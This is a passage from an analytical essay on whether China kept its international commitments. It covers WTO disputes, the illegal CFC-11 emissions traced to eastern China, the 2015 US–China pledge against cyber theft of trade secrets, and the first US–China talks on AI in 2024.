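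The effect faded even in Beijing. Tan argues that reform slowed because China met most of its entry terms on time, which left reformers without a deadline to invoke. Jiang and his premier, Zhu Rongji, handed power in 2003 to leaders with less control of the bureaucracy, and the agencies that ran industrial policy gained influence. Talks on another worldwide trade agreement broke down in 2006. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government spent $580 billion to support the economy, mostly through state firms and local governments. The assets of state firms had roughly doubled by 2012.

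Tu claims that WTO rules made it impossible for China to change direction at will, yet Tan describes a change of direction within five years of entry. Both can be right if the treaty bound China only on the points it spelled out. Tariffs stayed down and private companies kept the right to trade abroad, but state support for industry grew again because China's promises about it were vaguer and harder to enforce. The treaty strengthened the commerce ministry against its domestic rivals only while there were specific promises left to fulfil.

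### How the predictions turned out

Trade grew as Clinton had said it would. American goods exports to China rose from about $19 billion in 2001 to $106.3 billion in 2025, the latter figure from The Hawk's *US report casts China as systemic rival, not just trade challenge* (2026). Chinese exports to the United States grew by much more in dollar terms. Permanent trade relations did not lower American tariffs, but they removed the danger that Congress would suddenly raise them, so companies could safely move production to China.

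China moved partway toward a market economy, as predicted, and then stalled. By Tan's figures, the state's share of jobs fell from 40 per cent in 2001 to 20 per cent in 2008 and then stopped falling. Under Xi Jinping, who took over in 2012, state firms grew stronger and the Party tightened its supervision of private ones. Tan still thinks it is wrong to call the economy simply state-controlled, because many state firms in competitive industries respond to prices much as private firms do.

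The political prediction failed, although the first step in Clinton's argument came true. Most Chinese workers did leave state employment, and most of the population went online. But the Party blocked foreign websites, made Chinese internet companies remove content it disliked, and used the internet to watch people. It never let another party compete for power. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, which allowed Xi to stay on as president.

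For some years the prediction looked reasonable. Aldonas points out that a 1989 law let citizens sue government agencies, and that over the next decade they brought nearly 600,000 cases and won about 40 per cent. Legal reform continued after China joined the WTO, with new constitutional wording on human rights and private property in 2004. Xi later rejected judicial independence outright and strengthened the Party's control of the courts. Clinton also made a weaker claim, that China would change more inside the WTO than outside it. That claim can't be tested, because nobody knows how the Party would have ruled a poorer, more isolated China.

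### The dispute record

Although political convergence failed, China still changed measures that WTO tribunals had ruled illegal. A complaint begins with talks between the governments. If these fail, a panel of specialists hears the case, and until 2019 either side could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges. The loser then gets a reasonable period, normally no more than 15 months, to change the measure. If it does not, the winner may raise tariffs on the loser's goods, but only by enough to match the continuing harm.

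By October 2021 other members had brought 47 disputes against China over 34 separate matters, since several governments often complain about the same thing. Twenty-seven of these matters were complete. China had settled 15 by agreement and implemented rulings in the other 12. Six more were still in progress and one had lapsed. Lester and Zhu (2018), in *China's Response to WTO Complaints Filed Against It*, likewise counted 12 litigated matters, arising from 19 complaints.

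The European Union has since brought at least five more complaints against China, bringing the total past fifty. One concerns Chinese courts that set worldwide licence terms for patents, and in early 2026 China blocked the EU's first request for a panel in that case, according to EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026). A member can block a panel only once in each case. China lifted duties on Australian barley in 2023 and wine in 2024, before panels published their rulings. Australia's complaints may not have been the main reason, because China was repairing relations with a new government in Canberra at the time.

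China gave up little in many of the completed cases. It abolished tax rebates that favoured domestic chip makers and subsidies for wind-turbine makers that used Chinese parts, but both steps fitted reforms it was already planning. Two of the settlements came with no detailed account of what China had changed. The complainants also chose which cases to bring, and they preferred those they could prove. The record is therefore good evidence that China complied, but weaker evidence that WTO rules constrained it.

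China resisted more in cases about its own anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties. When it lost, it opened a new investigation and often kept the duty in place during it. Its duties on American chicken lasted more than seven years. Other members use similar tactics, and the rules permit considerable delay.

Apart from these tactics, China's compliance did not decline in step with its politics. Several of the larger changes, including ending export subsidies across seven industries in 2016, came after Xi began strengthening the state's role in the economy.

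### Rare earths

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, electric motors and guided weapons. Around 2010 China mined more than 90 per cent of the world's supply. It taxed and set quotas on exports, which made the metals more expensive abroad than at home and gave foreign manufacturers a reason to move to China. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the WTO in 2012.

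China replied that it was conserving a scarce resource and reducing pollution from its mines. WTO rules let members depart from many obligations for such reasons. But the Appellate Body had already ruled, in a case about other raw materials, that China could not use this defence for export taxes, because its entry terms banned most of them without mentioning the exception. Most other members may tax their exports freely, and China complained at the WTO of a "two tier membership". China could still defend its quotas on environmental grounds, but the judges found that they served Chinese industry rather than conservation.

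China abolished the quotas in January 2015 and the taxes that May. In doing so, it obeyed a rule that bound few other countries and gave up a policy it had publicly tied to control over its own natural resources. It gave up less than it would have in 2010, because high prices had since led foreign companies to open mines and use less of the metals. In 2011 and 2012, Chinese exporters did not fill their quotas.

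The ruling also covered only the products in the complaint, so in 2016 the United States and the EU had to bring new cases over similar restrictions on other raw materials. China then removed those restrictions. The 2014 ruling had removed two ways of restricting supply, but China could still use export licences. In April 2025, during a tariff fight with Washington, it began to require them for several rare earths, and some foreign car factories ran short of magnets. China justified the licences on national security grounds, much as Washington justifies its controls on advanced chips, and WTO rules contain a broad exception for national security.

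### Books and films

In 2007 the United States brought a complaint that concerned the Party's control of information. China let only state-owned companies import books, newspapers, recordings and films, and it restricted their distribution by foreign firms. The United States said this broke China's promise to let all companies trade. China answered that it needed the state importers to protect public morals, because they also checked the content.

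The Appellate Body accepted that China could censor imports and could in principle use public morals as a defence. But it found that China did not need to give state companies a monopoly to do this, since government officials could check the content themselves. China could therefore still block any book, as long as it did not reserve the import of permitted books for state companies.

China revised most of the rules. On paper, any company can now apply to import books and recordings, though outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials judge the applications fairly. China took about five years to deal with the case and never opened film importing. Instead, it agreed with the United States in February 2012 to admit 34 foreign films a year on revenue-sharing terms, up from 20, and to raise the foreign studios' share of ticket sales from 13 to 25 per cent. Film importing was China's only major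 failure to carry out a ruling in the 27 completed matters, and China provided compensation for it.

The Party could accept the ruling on books because it could still censor them no matter who imported them. State film companies and their supporters would not give way, so Beijing settled the film dispute by giving the complainant other concessions. The Party did not let a foreign tribunal weaken its control over what people read or watched in either case.

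### Obeying the rulings and keeping the system

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates American trade agreements, reports to Congress each year on China's record in the WTO. USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) covers China's adoption of market principles separately from its compliance with WTO rules, and devotes about half of its summary to what it calls China's non-market economy. When USTR released the previous year's report, Katherine Tai, then the trade representative, said that China still had a "state-directed, non-market approach" after 23 years of membership (USTR, 2025). An earlier edition attributed most of the harm to that approach rather than to China's "periodic non-compliance with existing WTO rules", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*.

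This complaint can be valid even if China has a good record of obeying rulings, because a ruling covers only the measures challenged in the case and does not oblige the loser to drop similar ones. After China ended its protection of car-parts makers in 2009, for instance, it spent heavily on subsidies for electric vehicles. Its partners also never secured a clear promise that China would give up its state-led economy. They obtained broad promises that markets would set most prices and that state firms would buy and sell on commercial grounds. But no member brought a case that relied on those promises in the first twenty years, so nobody knows how broadly a tribunal would have applied them.

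WTO remedies are also not retrospective. China charged 25 per cent on imported car parts that came as kits, instead of the 10 per cent tariff on parts. Foreign governments complained and won, and Lester and Zhu record that China repealed the charge by the end of August 2009. This took about three and a half years, and by then China had the second-largest car industry in the world. It did not have to refund the money or pay damages. In the simple model of cheating set out earlier, such a state keeps its gain *g* and suffers almost no loss *L* if it changes the measure by the deadline, so even certain detection cannot deter a short violation.

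The third difficulty is proving that a subsidy exists. A tariff is easy to check because the government publishes it and customs officers charge it. A subsidy may be a cheap loan from a state bank to a steel mill, on terms that neither discloses. To challenge the loan, another government must show that it was cheaper than a market loan and that the bank was acting as a "public body". The Appellate Body ruled in 2011 that state ownership is not enough to prove this, and that the bank must exercise governmental authority. The Party appoints the bank's senior managers and can tell them what it wants without a written order. China's trading partners also complain that it reports its subsidies to the WTO late and incompletely.

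Pressure to hand over technology is just as hard to document, because officials can apply it in conversation and companies that want to stay in China may not testify. A Chinese law in force since 2020 prohibits the practice, but outsiders cannot tell from the law what happens in private meetings. During a quarrel with Australia in 2020, Chinese officials reportedly told importers to stop buying Australian coal. The officials issued no public decision that Australia could have challenged.

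The difficulty can be overstated. Many Chinese subsidies did appear in public documents, which the United States used to get some of them removed. American and European investigators have often concluded that Chinese state banks are public bodies, and have imposed duties on that basis. USTR also has an incentive to call the rules useless, because doing so helps justify tariffs that the rules forbid.

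Aldonas proposes a way to challenge China's system as a whole. WTO law allows a complaint when a member's conduct deprives others of benefits they could reasonably have expected, even if it breaks no specific rule. China's partners could argue that they agreed to its entry because of the reforms then under way, and that Xi's reversal of those reforms has taken away part of what they bargained for. Such complaints have rarely succeeded, and a state that loses one must offer some adjustment but does not have to withdraw the measure. A tribunal would also have to decide how much reform other members were entitled to expect from a one-party state.

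### The United States and the tribunal

The United States has itself done much to weaken the WTO's ability to enforce its rules. It has long objected that the Appellate Body invented obligations that members had never accepted, and it has blocked appointments to the body in protest. Since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear appeals. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), Colombia proposed on 24 November 2026, on behalf of 132 members, to start choosing new judges. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States again refused. A panel's ruling is not binding while an appeal is pending, so a losing member can now escape the ruling by appealing it.

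Washington has used this escape in its disputes with China. In 2018 President Trump began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods under Section 301, an American law against unfair trade practices. Gao considers them a clear breach of the tariff ceilings and of the duty to treat members alike. In September 2020 a panel upheld China's complaint about extra duties on about $250 billion of goods (Space War, *WTO faults US over Trump's China tariffs*, 2020). The American government called the WTO "completely inadequate" to deal with China (Space War, *WTO 'completely inadequate' on China trade violations*, 2020). The United States appealed the ruling, and the tariffs stayed in place.

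The same thing happened in 2026 over tax credits for clean energy. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gives power producers a bonus credit if they use enough American-made steel and equipment. On 30 January a panel ruled for China and recommended that the United States withdraw the bonuses by 1 October, according to The Business Times' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026). The Office of the US Trade Representative said the ruling proved that WTO rules could not deal with China's excess factory capacity. China's commerce ministry told Washington to respect the decision, according to People's Daily Online's *WTO ruling in China case against U.S. Inflation Reduction Act* (2026). The United States had appealed by the end of February. About 15 years earlier, Washington had persuaded China to drop its own subsidies for wind-turbine makers that used local parts.

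China's commerce ministry has published its own reports on American compliance since 2023. They accuse the United States of bullying other countries with tariffs and of subsidising its industries while condemning subsidies elsewhere. The reports are as partisan as the American ones, but a WTO panel ruling supports the charge about tariffs.

China has not always behaved better than the United States. In 2023 a panel ruled against tariffs China had imposed in retaliation for American duties on steel and aluminium, and China, like the United States, has appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body even though it has no members to hear cases. But China has joined the European Union and others in an interim arrangement that sends appeals to arbitrators, which the United States has not joined.

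The United States, the established power, turned against the WTO bargain before China did, although Fearon's argument about shifting power suggests that trouble would come from the rising state. China had accepted heavier obligations than most members, but the benefits of membership grew with its exports, so each year it had more to lose by leaving. By 2009 it was the world's largest exporter. Americans had expected China's political system to change as the country grew, and when it did not, Washington came to see the 2001 terms as a mistake.

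## China and the ozone treaty

China joined the Montreal Protocol in June 1991, ten years before it entered the WTO, and other governments paid much of the cost of its compliance. The 1987 treaty phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Its first targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam.

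### Why China joined

China stayed out of the ozone treaty at first. Rich countries had caused most of the damage, and Chinese factories were only starting to make refrigerators for a population of more than a billion. In London in June 1990, the members improved the terms by setting up the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay the extra cost of converting factories in developing ones. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more if other large developing countries, chiefly China and India, joined.

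Developing countries also got 10 to 15 years longer to comply (Yang 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*). Industrialised countries had to give up CFCs by the end of 1995, while China had until 2010.

The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members could not buy CFCs from these countries, and after a few years they could not sell CFCs to them or import their refrigerators and other goods containing CFCs. China hoped to export appliances, so by staying out it risked losing customers as well as CFC suppliers.

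In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories over the next decade. In 2001 it approved about $54 million to move foam makers off CFC-11, which forms the bubbles in rigid foam. Smaller plans covered other industries, including cigarette makers, who used CFC-11 to puff up tobacco. *Tobacco Sector Plan for CFC-11 Phaseout in China* (2003), from the UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, includes accounts and reports on dismantled equipment. China shut its last ordinary CFC plants in July 2007, two and a half years early, and kept only a little production for asthma inhalers.

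China's use of CFCs had been growing when it joined the treaty, so the phase-out was probably a real constraint. Foreign donors paid for most of it. According to Yang, no country has received more from the treaty's Multilateral Fund.

### A gas that declined too slowly

Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so emissions continue long after production stops. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) tracked the gas at remote sites around the world. Most of the team worked at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). From 2002 to 2012 the concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year. The decline should then have sped up as less gas remained in the old foam, but from 2015 to 2017 the concentration fell by only about 1.0 part per trillion a year.

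Scientists can turn such a change into an estimate of emissions because they know roughly how fast sunlight in the stratosphere destroys the gas. If the average molecule lasts 57.5 years, then each year

change in total = emissions − total / 57.5

In round numbers, the atmosphere held 5.9 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the late 2000s, so 103,000 tonnes broke down each year. Emissions added 54,000 tonnes a year, and the total fell by 49,000. A decade later, the atmosphere held 5.4 million tonnes and 94,000 broke down each year, but emissions had risen to 67,000, so the total fell by only 27,000 a year.

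Montzka and colleagues used a fuller version, which treats the hemispheres separately, and put the rise in emissions at 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year. But a change in high-altitude winds could also have slowed the decline, by carrying less CFC-11 up to where sunlight destroys it. The difference between the hemispheres helped to show that emissions had risen. Most emissions come from the north, so CFC-11 is more concentrated there than in the south, and this gap grew by 50 per cent. When the team simulated the atmosphere with the actual winds and constant emissions, the gap did not grow. The winds still explained part of the slower decline, and the team warned that its figure for the rise might be up to 50 per cent too high.

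Leaks from old foam were an unlikely explanation. The fraction of the remaining gas leaking out would have had to double within 15 years, and demolition should have released the gas first in rich countries such as the United States, where emissions were falling. Somebody was probably making CFC-11 again, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Samples from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia. After 2012, autumn air that was rich in CFC-11 was also rich in other industrial gases that the region emits in large amounts.

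The rise began around 2013, and the team published its findings in May 2018. A five-year delay would be far too long for a weapon that a state could finish in two years, but ozone damage builds up slowly enough for a late correction to help.

### Stations downwind

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed the search with two stations much closer to the source. One is at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and the other on Hateruma, a small Japanese island east of Taiwan. Polluted air from the continent adds short peaks to the steady background reading each station gets from clean ocean air, and the CFC-11 peaks had grown.

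Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how the team used weather data to simulate the movement of pollution plumes. The method starts with a guessed map of emissions, calculates what the stations would have recorded, and adjusts the map until the calculated peaks match the recorded ones. By this estimate, eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase made up at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

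Nobody could locate the source of the remaining emissions. The two stations receive too little air from western China to measure its emissions, and few other stations cover the rest of Asia, Africa or South America. Air samples also cannot show who released a gas. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* says the study could not identify the industry responsible.

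### What foam makers admitted

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had already questioned companies in the industry most likely to be using CFC-11. Its investigators searched online for Chinese companies that made foam or sold the ingredients, and found 25, according to UPI (2018). They spoke to owners or operators at 21, and 18 admitted using CFC-11. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) concluded that this was common practice across the industry. Companies found online are not a random sample, and sellers may exaggerate, but laboratory tests in EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* later confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples from some of these companies.

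The Protocol had helped make the banned gas, CFC-11, tempting to use. Under the treaty, China was also phasing out the legal substitute, HCFC-141b, which harms the ozone layer less. Yang reports EIA's view that this phase-out and stricter building standards drove up the substitute's price. One company told EIA that HCFC-141b cost 1,000 yuan (about $150) a tonne more than CFC-11, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"*. Fines started at 5,000 yuan, so a company could save enough to pay the smallest fine by using five tonnes of CFC-11.

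Some companies had also learned to hide violations from inspectors. One factory kept a stock of the legal chemical "just for show". A representative of another said that local environmental officers phoned him before city inspections and told him to shut the factory, and that the workers then hid.

### Denial and inspection

At a Protocol meeting in Vienna in July 2018, China's delegation accused EIA of making "baseless accusations" in its report and said that nine of the 19 named companies had shown no sign of CFC-11. It was still investigating another nine and waiting for test results from the last. A Chinese embassy spokesperson later wrote to *The Guardian* that inspectors had found the gas at one of the 13 companies checked so far, according to VASA's *Rising CFC-11 emissions a result of commercial use in China* (2018).

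The delegation had changed its tone by the next meeting, in Quito in November. Yang reports that it admitted China had an "extremely weak" system for monitoring ozone-depleting substances. It did not dwell on the scientific uncertainty or the untraced emissions.

China described its enforcement in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). In July 2018 the environment ministry demolished two secret CFC-11 plants. One was behind a seafood workshop in Dandong, and the other was inside an idle factory in Henan province, where officials found 29.9 tonnes of the gas. They destroyed a third plant, also in Henan, in May 2019. Police arrested two suspects there and were looking for two more. None of the three cases had yet led to a reported conviction.

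Inspectors visited 1,172 companies between August and October 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan. The average fine was about 233,000 yuan, roughly what a company would save by using 233 tonnes of CFC-11. A fine that size is a weak deterrent for a large user. The ministry promised higher penalties by 2020, but the new rules came only in 2024.

Controlling the raw material was more promising. Illegal producers of CFC-11 need carbon tetrachloride, a by-product of chemical plants. In Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*, Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, urged the government to concentrate on it. From June 2019 the ministry kept inspectors at all 16 plants that generated it, in two-week shifts, and ordered the plants to install meters. These plants are much easier to watch than the foam makers. Up to 3,500 small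 and medium-sized foam makers could have switched to CFC-11, according to an EIA estimate reported by Global Insulation.

Even after these raids, a Chinese industry association called significant use of CFC-11 "impossible", according to *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) in the state newspaper China Daily. The association reasoned that sales of legal foaming agents matched the country's output of foam. But that comparison depends on accurate company records, and one company had told EIA that sellers could label CFC-11 mixtures as HCFC-141b. That summer, inspectors tested products from 322 companies and sent samples from 37 of them for laboratory checks.

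The atmosphere provided a test that did not rely on anyone's records.

| Emissions of CFC-11, thousand tonnes a year | 2008–2012 | At the higher level | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 ± 10 | 69 ± 10 (2014–2018) | 52 ± 10 |
| Eastern mainland China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | about 15 (2014–2017) | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

The uncertainty in the global totals comes mostly from not knowing exactly how long the gas lasts in the atmosphere. This affects every year's estimate alike, so scientists know the changes in emissions more precisely than the levels. Global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019 alone. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30 per cent of the fall from the 2014–2017 level, so emissions probably fell elsewhere too. The pandemic cannot explain the change, because it began later.

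Beijing's crackdown may not fully explain the fall in CFC-11 emissions. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride and of CFC-12, a gas that CFC-11 plants can also release, began to fall one to two years before its emissions of CFC-11. This suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018, and that part of the decline came before anyone had published the discovery. Still, the decline could have reversed if the authorities had done nothing.

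### The state or its companies?

The Soviet government created and paid for Biopreparat, so the breach of the germ-weapons ban was state policy. Nobody has produced comparable evidence that China's government directed the production of CFC-11. The known plants were small and hidden from regulators, and the national government had little to gain. Scientists infer that unreported production worldwide was 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. Even if all of it was Chinese, saving $150 a tonne would be worth only $4 million to $15 million a year, spread over many companies. China had received far more than that from the fund.

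The small size of the three plants is weak support for Yang's conclusion that there was no widespread return to CFC production. Officials seized about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 at the three sites, less than 1 per cent of the annual rise in eastern China's emissions alone. Other plants must have closed before the inspectors came or evaded them, and nobody knows how large those plants were.

Beijing also had some warning. Hou reports 14 Chinese cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018, in which officials seized 84 tonnes. The ministry seems to have treated these as isolated crimes. According to Yang, it closely monitored the roughly 50 licensed producers of ozone-depleting chemicals but did not expect foam makers to start using CFC-11 again. Its inspectors had no routine way to detect CFC-11 after suppliers blended it with other ingredients.

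The evidence therefore suggests that companies evaded the rules, helped by at least one group of local officials and by the central government's neglect. Who was responsible makes no difference to the ozone layer, but it does affect the remedy. Other countries needed Beijing to enforce a policy it already had, and exposure gave it a reason to do so. If the leadership had ordered the production, exposure might only have led it to hide the production better.

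### What made the correction possible

China could not block the foreign instruments or edit their results. NOAA, which ran one network, is a US government agency and so not fully neutral, but a second network, run largely by universities and research institutes in several countries, measured the same decline. The Protocol had no air monitoring of its own, and one member told the Quito meeting it was alarming that outsiders had detected the emissions. Few other activities can be measured so well from a distance. A data centre, for example, releases no gas that shows what its chips are computing.

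The benefits of membership gave China some reason to respond to the measurements. Japan warned in Vienna that it might be difficult to keep supporting the fund at the same level if developing countries were still producing CFC-11. Members never formally found China in breach, and Yang thinks China's openness after its first denials helped it avoid such a finding. The environment ministry invited EIA to Beijing and to its public ozone events.

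China also had little to lose by giving up CFC-11. Foam makers had a legal substitute that was only slightly more expensive, the military had no need for the gas, and rivals could not exploit China's restraint. The same government was much slower to act when it stood to lose a customer or an ally, as with missile parts or reactors for Pakistan.

### The test of HFC-23

Emissions of another gas, HFC-23, have since been a test of whether China's controls improved. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, which is used as a refrigerant and as a raw material for plastics. It does almost no harm to the ozone layer, but over a century a tonne of it warms the climate more than 12,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Protocol to HFCs, and China accepted it in 2021. Members must destroy the HFC-23 that their factories generate, as far as practicable.

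Burning HFC-23 costs money and yields nothing to sell, so a company that isn't paid to burn it saves money by releasing it. Under an earlier UN scheme, companies could earn carbon credits by burning the gas, and Yang notes that some produced extra to be paid for destroying it. Global HFC-23 emissions reached almost 16,000 tonnes in 2018, a record at the time, although the reductions that China and India had reported should have brought them down steeply.

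*China's work progress on HFC-23 emission control*, by FECO, an agency of the environment ministry, says that outside auditors checked 18 HCFC-22 producers in 2021 and that FECO then gave companies technical requirements for controlling HFC-23. But Yang reports that unexpected HFC-23 emissions have again raised suspicion of China since 2022, as have recent measurements of methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone. In October 2024 the United States proposed a decision on HFC-23, China responded with its own draft, and the treaty's members agreed on a final text.

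China's responsibility for the excess HFC-23 is less certain than it was for CFC-11. If it is confirmed, Beijing will have a weaker excuse, because HFC-23 comes from a small number of factories that its own auditors have visited. China has been building stations to measure ozone-depleting gases since 2021, and in 2024 the Protocol's members approved $400,000 to assess sites for new stations in other parts of the world.

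## US–China pledges without inspection: cyber theft and AI

The United States and China have exchanged promises about the theft of trade secrets and about military decisions left to software. None of these promises is a treaty, and no inspector checks whether they are kept. Neither subject has an equivalent of the air stations that exposed China's illegal CFC-11.

### The pledge of September 2015

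Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised each other on 25 September 2015 that their governments would not "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The promise covered trade secrets and other confidential business information, and applied only to theft meant to give companies or industries a commercial advantage.

The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. Earlier that year, the US government had discovered that hackers whom officials linked to China had copied the records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. The pledge would not have forbidden this, because governments use such files to find spies, not to sell goods. The United States wanted the exception because its own agencies break into foreign networks. Chinese state media had been calling the Americans hypocrites since 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence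 contractor, leaked documents about those operations.

The word "knowingly" created another exception. Beijing could answer an accusation by saying it had not known, as with the ring magnets a Chinese company sold to Pakistan.

Xi made the promise under threat of sanctions. In April 2015, Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious cyber attacks. That summer, newspapers reported that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. A week before Xi's visit, Obama told American executives that the coming measures would show China this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset", according to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). After the pledge, Obama did not impose the sanctions.

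### Counting break-ins

FireEye, an American security company, studied whether the pledge had made a difference. It reviewed 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, and counted each time one of them broke into a victim's network from outside. The data came from its investigations and monitoring for clients. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it found 262 such break-ins, 182 of them in the United States.

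FireEye linked break-ins to China by combining clues such as the language settings in the hackers' software, their working hours and their choice of victims. Hackers can plant false clues, but they also make mistakes that are hard to fake consistently. FireEye was less sure who gave the orders. It thought the 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, with varying degrees of state support.

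Intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise. The Obama administration was more cautious, with a senior official saying that the government was "still doing an assessment", according to a longer version of the story that NDTV carried.

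The American national security blog emptywheel pointed out that companies often call in investigators months or years after a break-in, so the count for early 2016 might rise as more victims discovered break-ins. FireEye's examples include a group that first entered an American software company in December 2012 and was looking at files there again in 2016. Late discovery could have exaggerated the fall in the final months, but it is a poorer explanation for the fall in 2014, because those victims had had two years to notice by June 2016.

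Even a confirmed break-in did not prove a breach of the pledge. FireEye listed ten cases of activity against companies from late 2015 to mid-2016. It did not report seeing trade secrets leave the network after the pledge in any of them, though in two the hackers had gathered files they were probably about to send. Several targets had both military and commercial value. Navigation software, for example, can guide a missile or a delivery van, and an investigator who sees hackers copy it cannot tell who will use it.

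An accuser therefore has to discover the break-in, connect it to the Chinese state and show a commercial purpose. Suppose investigators discover half of all break-ins, connect four-fifths of those to the state, and show a commercial purpose in a quarter of the cases they have connected. They could then prove a violation of the pledge in only 10 per cent of all break-ins. Thieves keep what they have copied, so in the simple model of cheating the punishment would have to be more than ten times as large as the gain to deter them. Washington could instead punish on suspicion, as it threatened to do in 2015. But if it punished China whether or not the theft had stopped, China would have no reason to stop.

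### Why the break-ins fell

The decline began more than a year before Obama and Xi reached their agreement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, publicly accuses a Chinese army unit of years of corporate theft |
| April 2014 | More than 70 intrusions |
| May 2014 | The United States indicts five Chinese army officers for commercial hacking |
| Mid-2014 | The decline begins |
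| April 2015 | Obama signs the order allowing sanctions |
| September 2015 | The pledge |
| December 2015 | Xi moves military hacking into a new Strategic Support Force |
| May 2016 | Fewer than five intrusions |

The indictments best fit the timing of the decline, which started within months of them. They were the first American charges against foreign officials for this kind of hacking. The army officers were in China, beyond the reach of American courts, so the charges mattered mainly as a sign that Washington was willing to go further. In August 2014 prosecutors also charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, over the theft of designs for American military aircraft, and he later pleaded guilty.

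Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces is also a plausible cause of the decline, though its largest change came long after the decline had begun. He had been fighting corruption since he took power in late 2012, including among officers who used state resources for their own purposes. An officer who hacked foreign companies in the evenings and sold what he stole would have been an obvious target. Xi also wanted military hackers to work on military problems, and disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea gave them plenty to do. If this explanation is right, commercial theft would have fallen even if Obama had asked for nothing.

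The hackers may also have become better at hiding. One group replaced many of its tools after researchers exposed them in late 2014. Another used the same tools against chemical companies from mid-2014 until June 2016. FireEye found no sign of a coordinated move to stealthier methods, but a group that hid well enough would not appear in its data.

FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment during the summit. Kevin Mandia, its chief executive, said that the various causes, including the threat of sanctions, had "all contributed". The pledge can explain only the later part of the decline, while American pressure can explain more of it because it began in 2014 and led to the pledge.

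### Renewed accusations

The American government's assessment of China's compliance worsened over the next three years. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three men from a security company in Guangzhou with hacking that had continued until that year. One victim was Trimble, an American maker of satellite-navigation equipment, which lost commercial files in 2015 and 2016. The prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government, so it was hard to say whether the case breached its pledge not to "knowingly support" such theft. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative accused the Chinese government of continuing to steal from American companies. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the bounds of the agreement, though he accepted that attacks had fallen sharply after it.

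The most detailed accusation came in December 2018, when US prosecutors charged two men with working with the Tianjin bureau of China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service. The hackers had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, which gave them access to those firms too. Britain joined the United States in calling this a violation of China's promises. China's foreign ministry replied that the United States had invented the charges and the Chinese government had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets.

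The US government had a motive to accuse China in 2018, because it was using Chinese theft to justify new tariffs. Allied governments agreed with the charge, which makes it more credible, although much of the evidence remained secret. According to the indictment, the campaign against computer-service companies began around 2014. If that is right, some of the theft continued throughout the period in which FireEye recorded a decline, and "renewed" is only partly accurate. The officers charged in 2014 belonged to the army, while the men charged in 2018 worked with an intelligence service that took more trouble to avoid attention.

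China therefore probably reduced its commercial hacking while it faced a credible threat of sanctions. Nobody has shown that the hacking stopped, and the reduction ended after relations worsened.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments began discussing AI after Xi met President Joe Biden at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. Their officials held a first formal session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House called the exchange candid and constructive, and said the Americans had raised China's misuse of AI. China's foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology and wanted the United Nations to lead on AI rules.

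Participants later gave the Los Angeles Times a blunter account, published in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Americans brought a large delegation and wanted to discuss the danger of losing control of advanced systems. The Chinese officials treated this as an academic question and turned to export controls, the American rules that keep the most advanced chips out of China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally saw any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". The suspicion was understandable, because a limit that freezes both sides where they are favours whoever is ahead, and Washington was already trying to slow China down.

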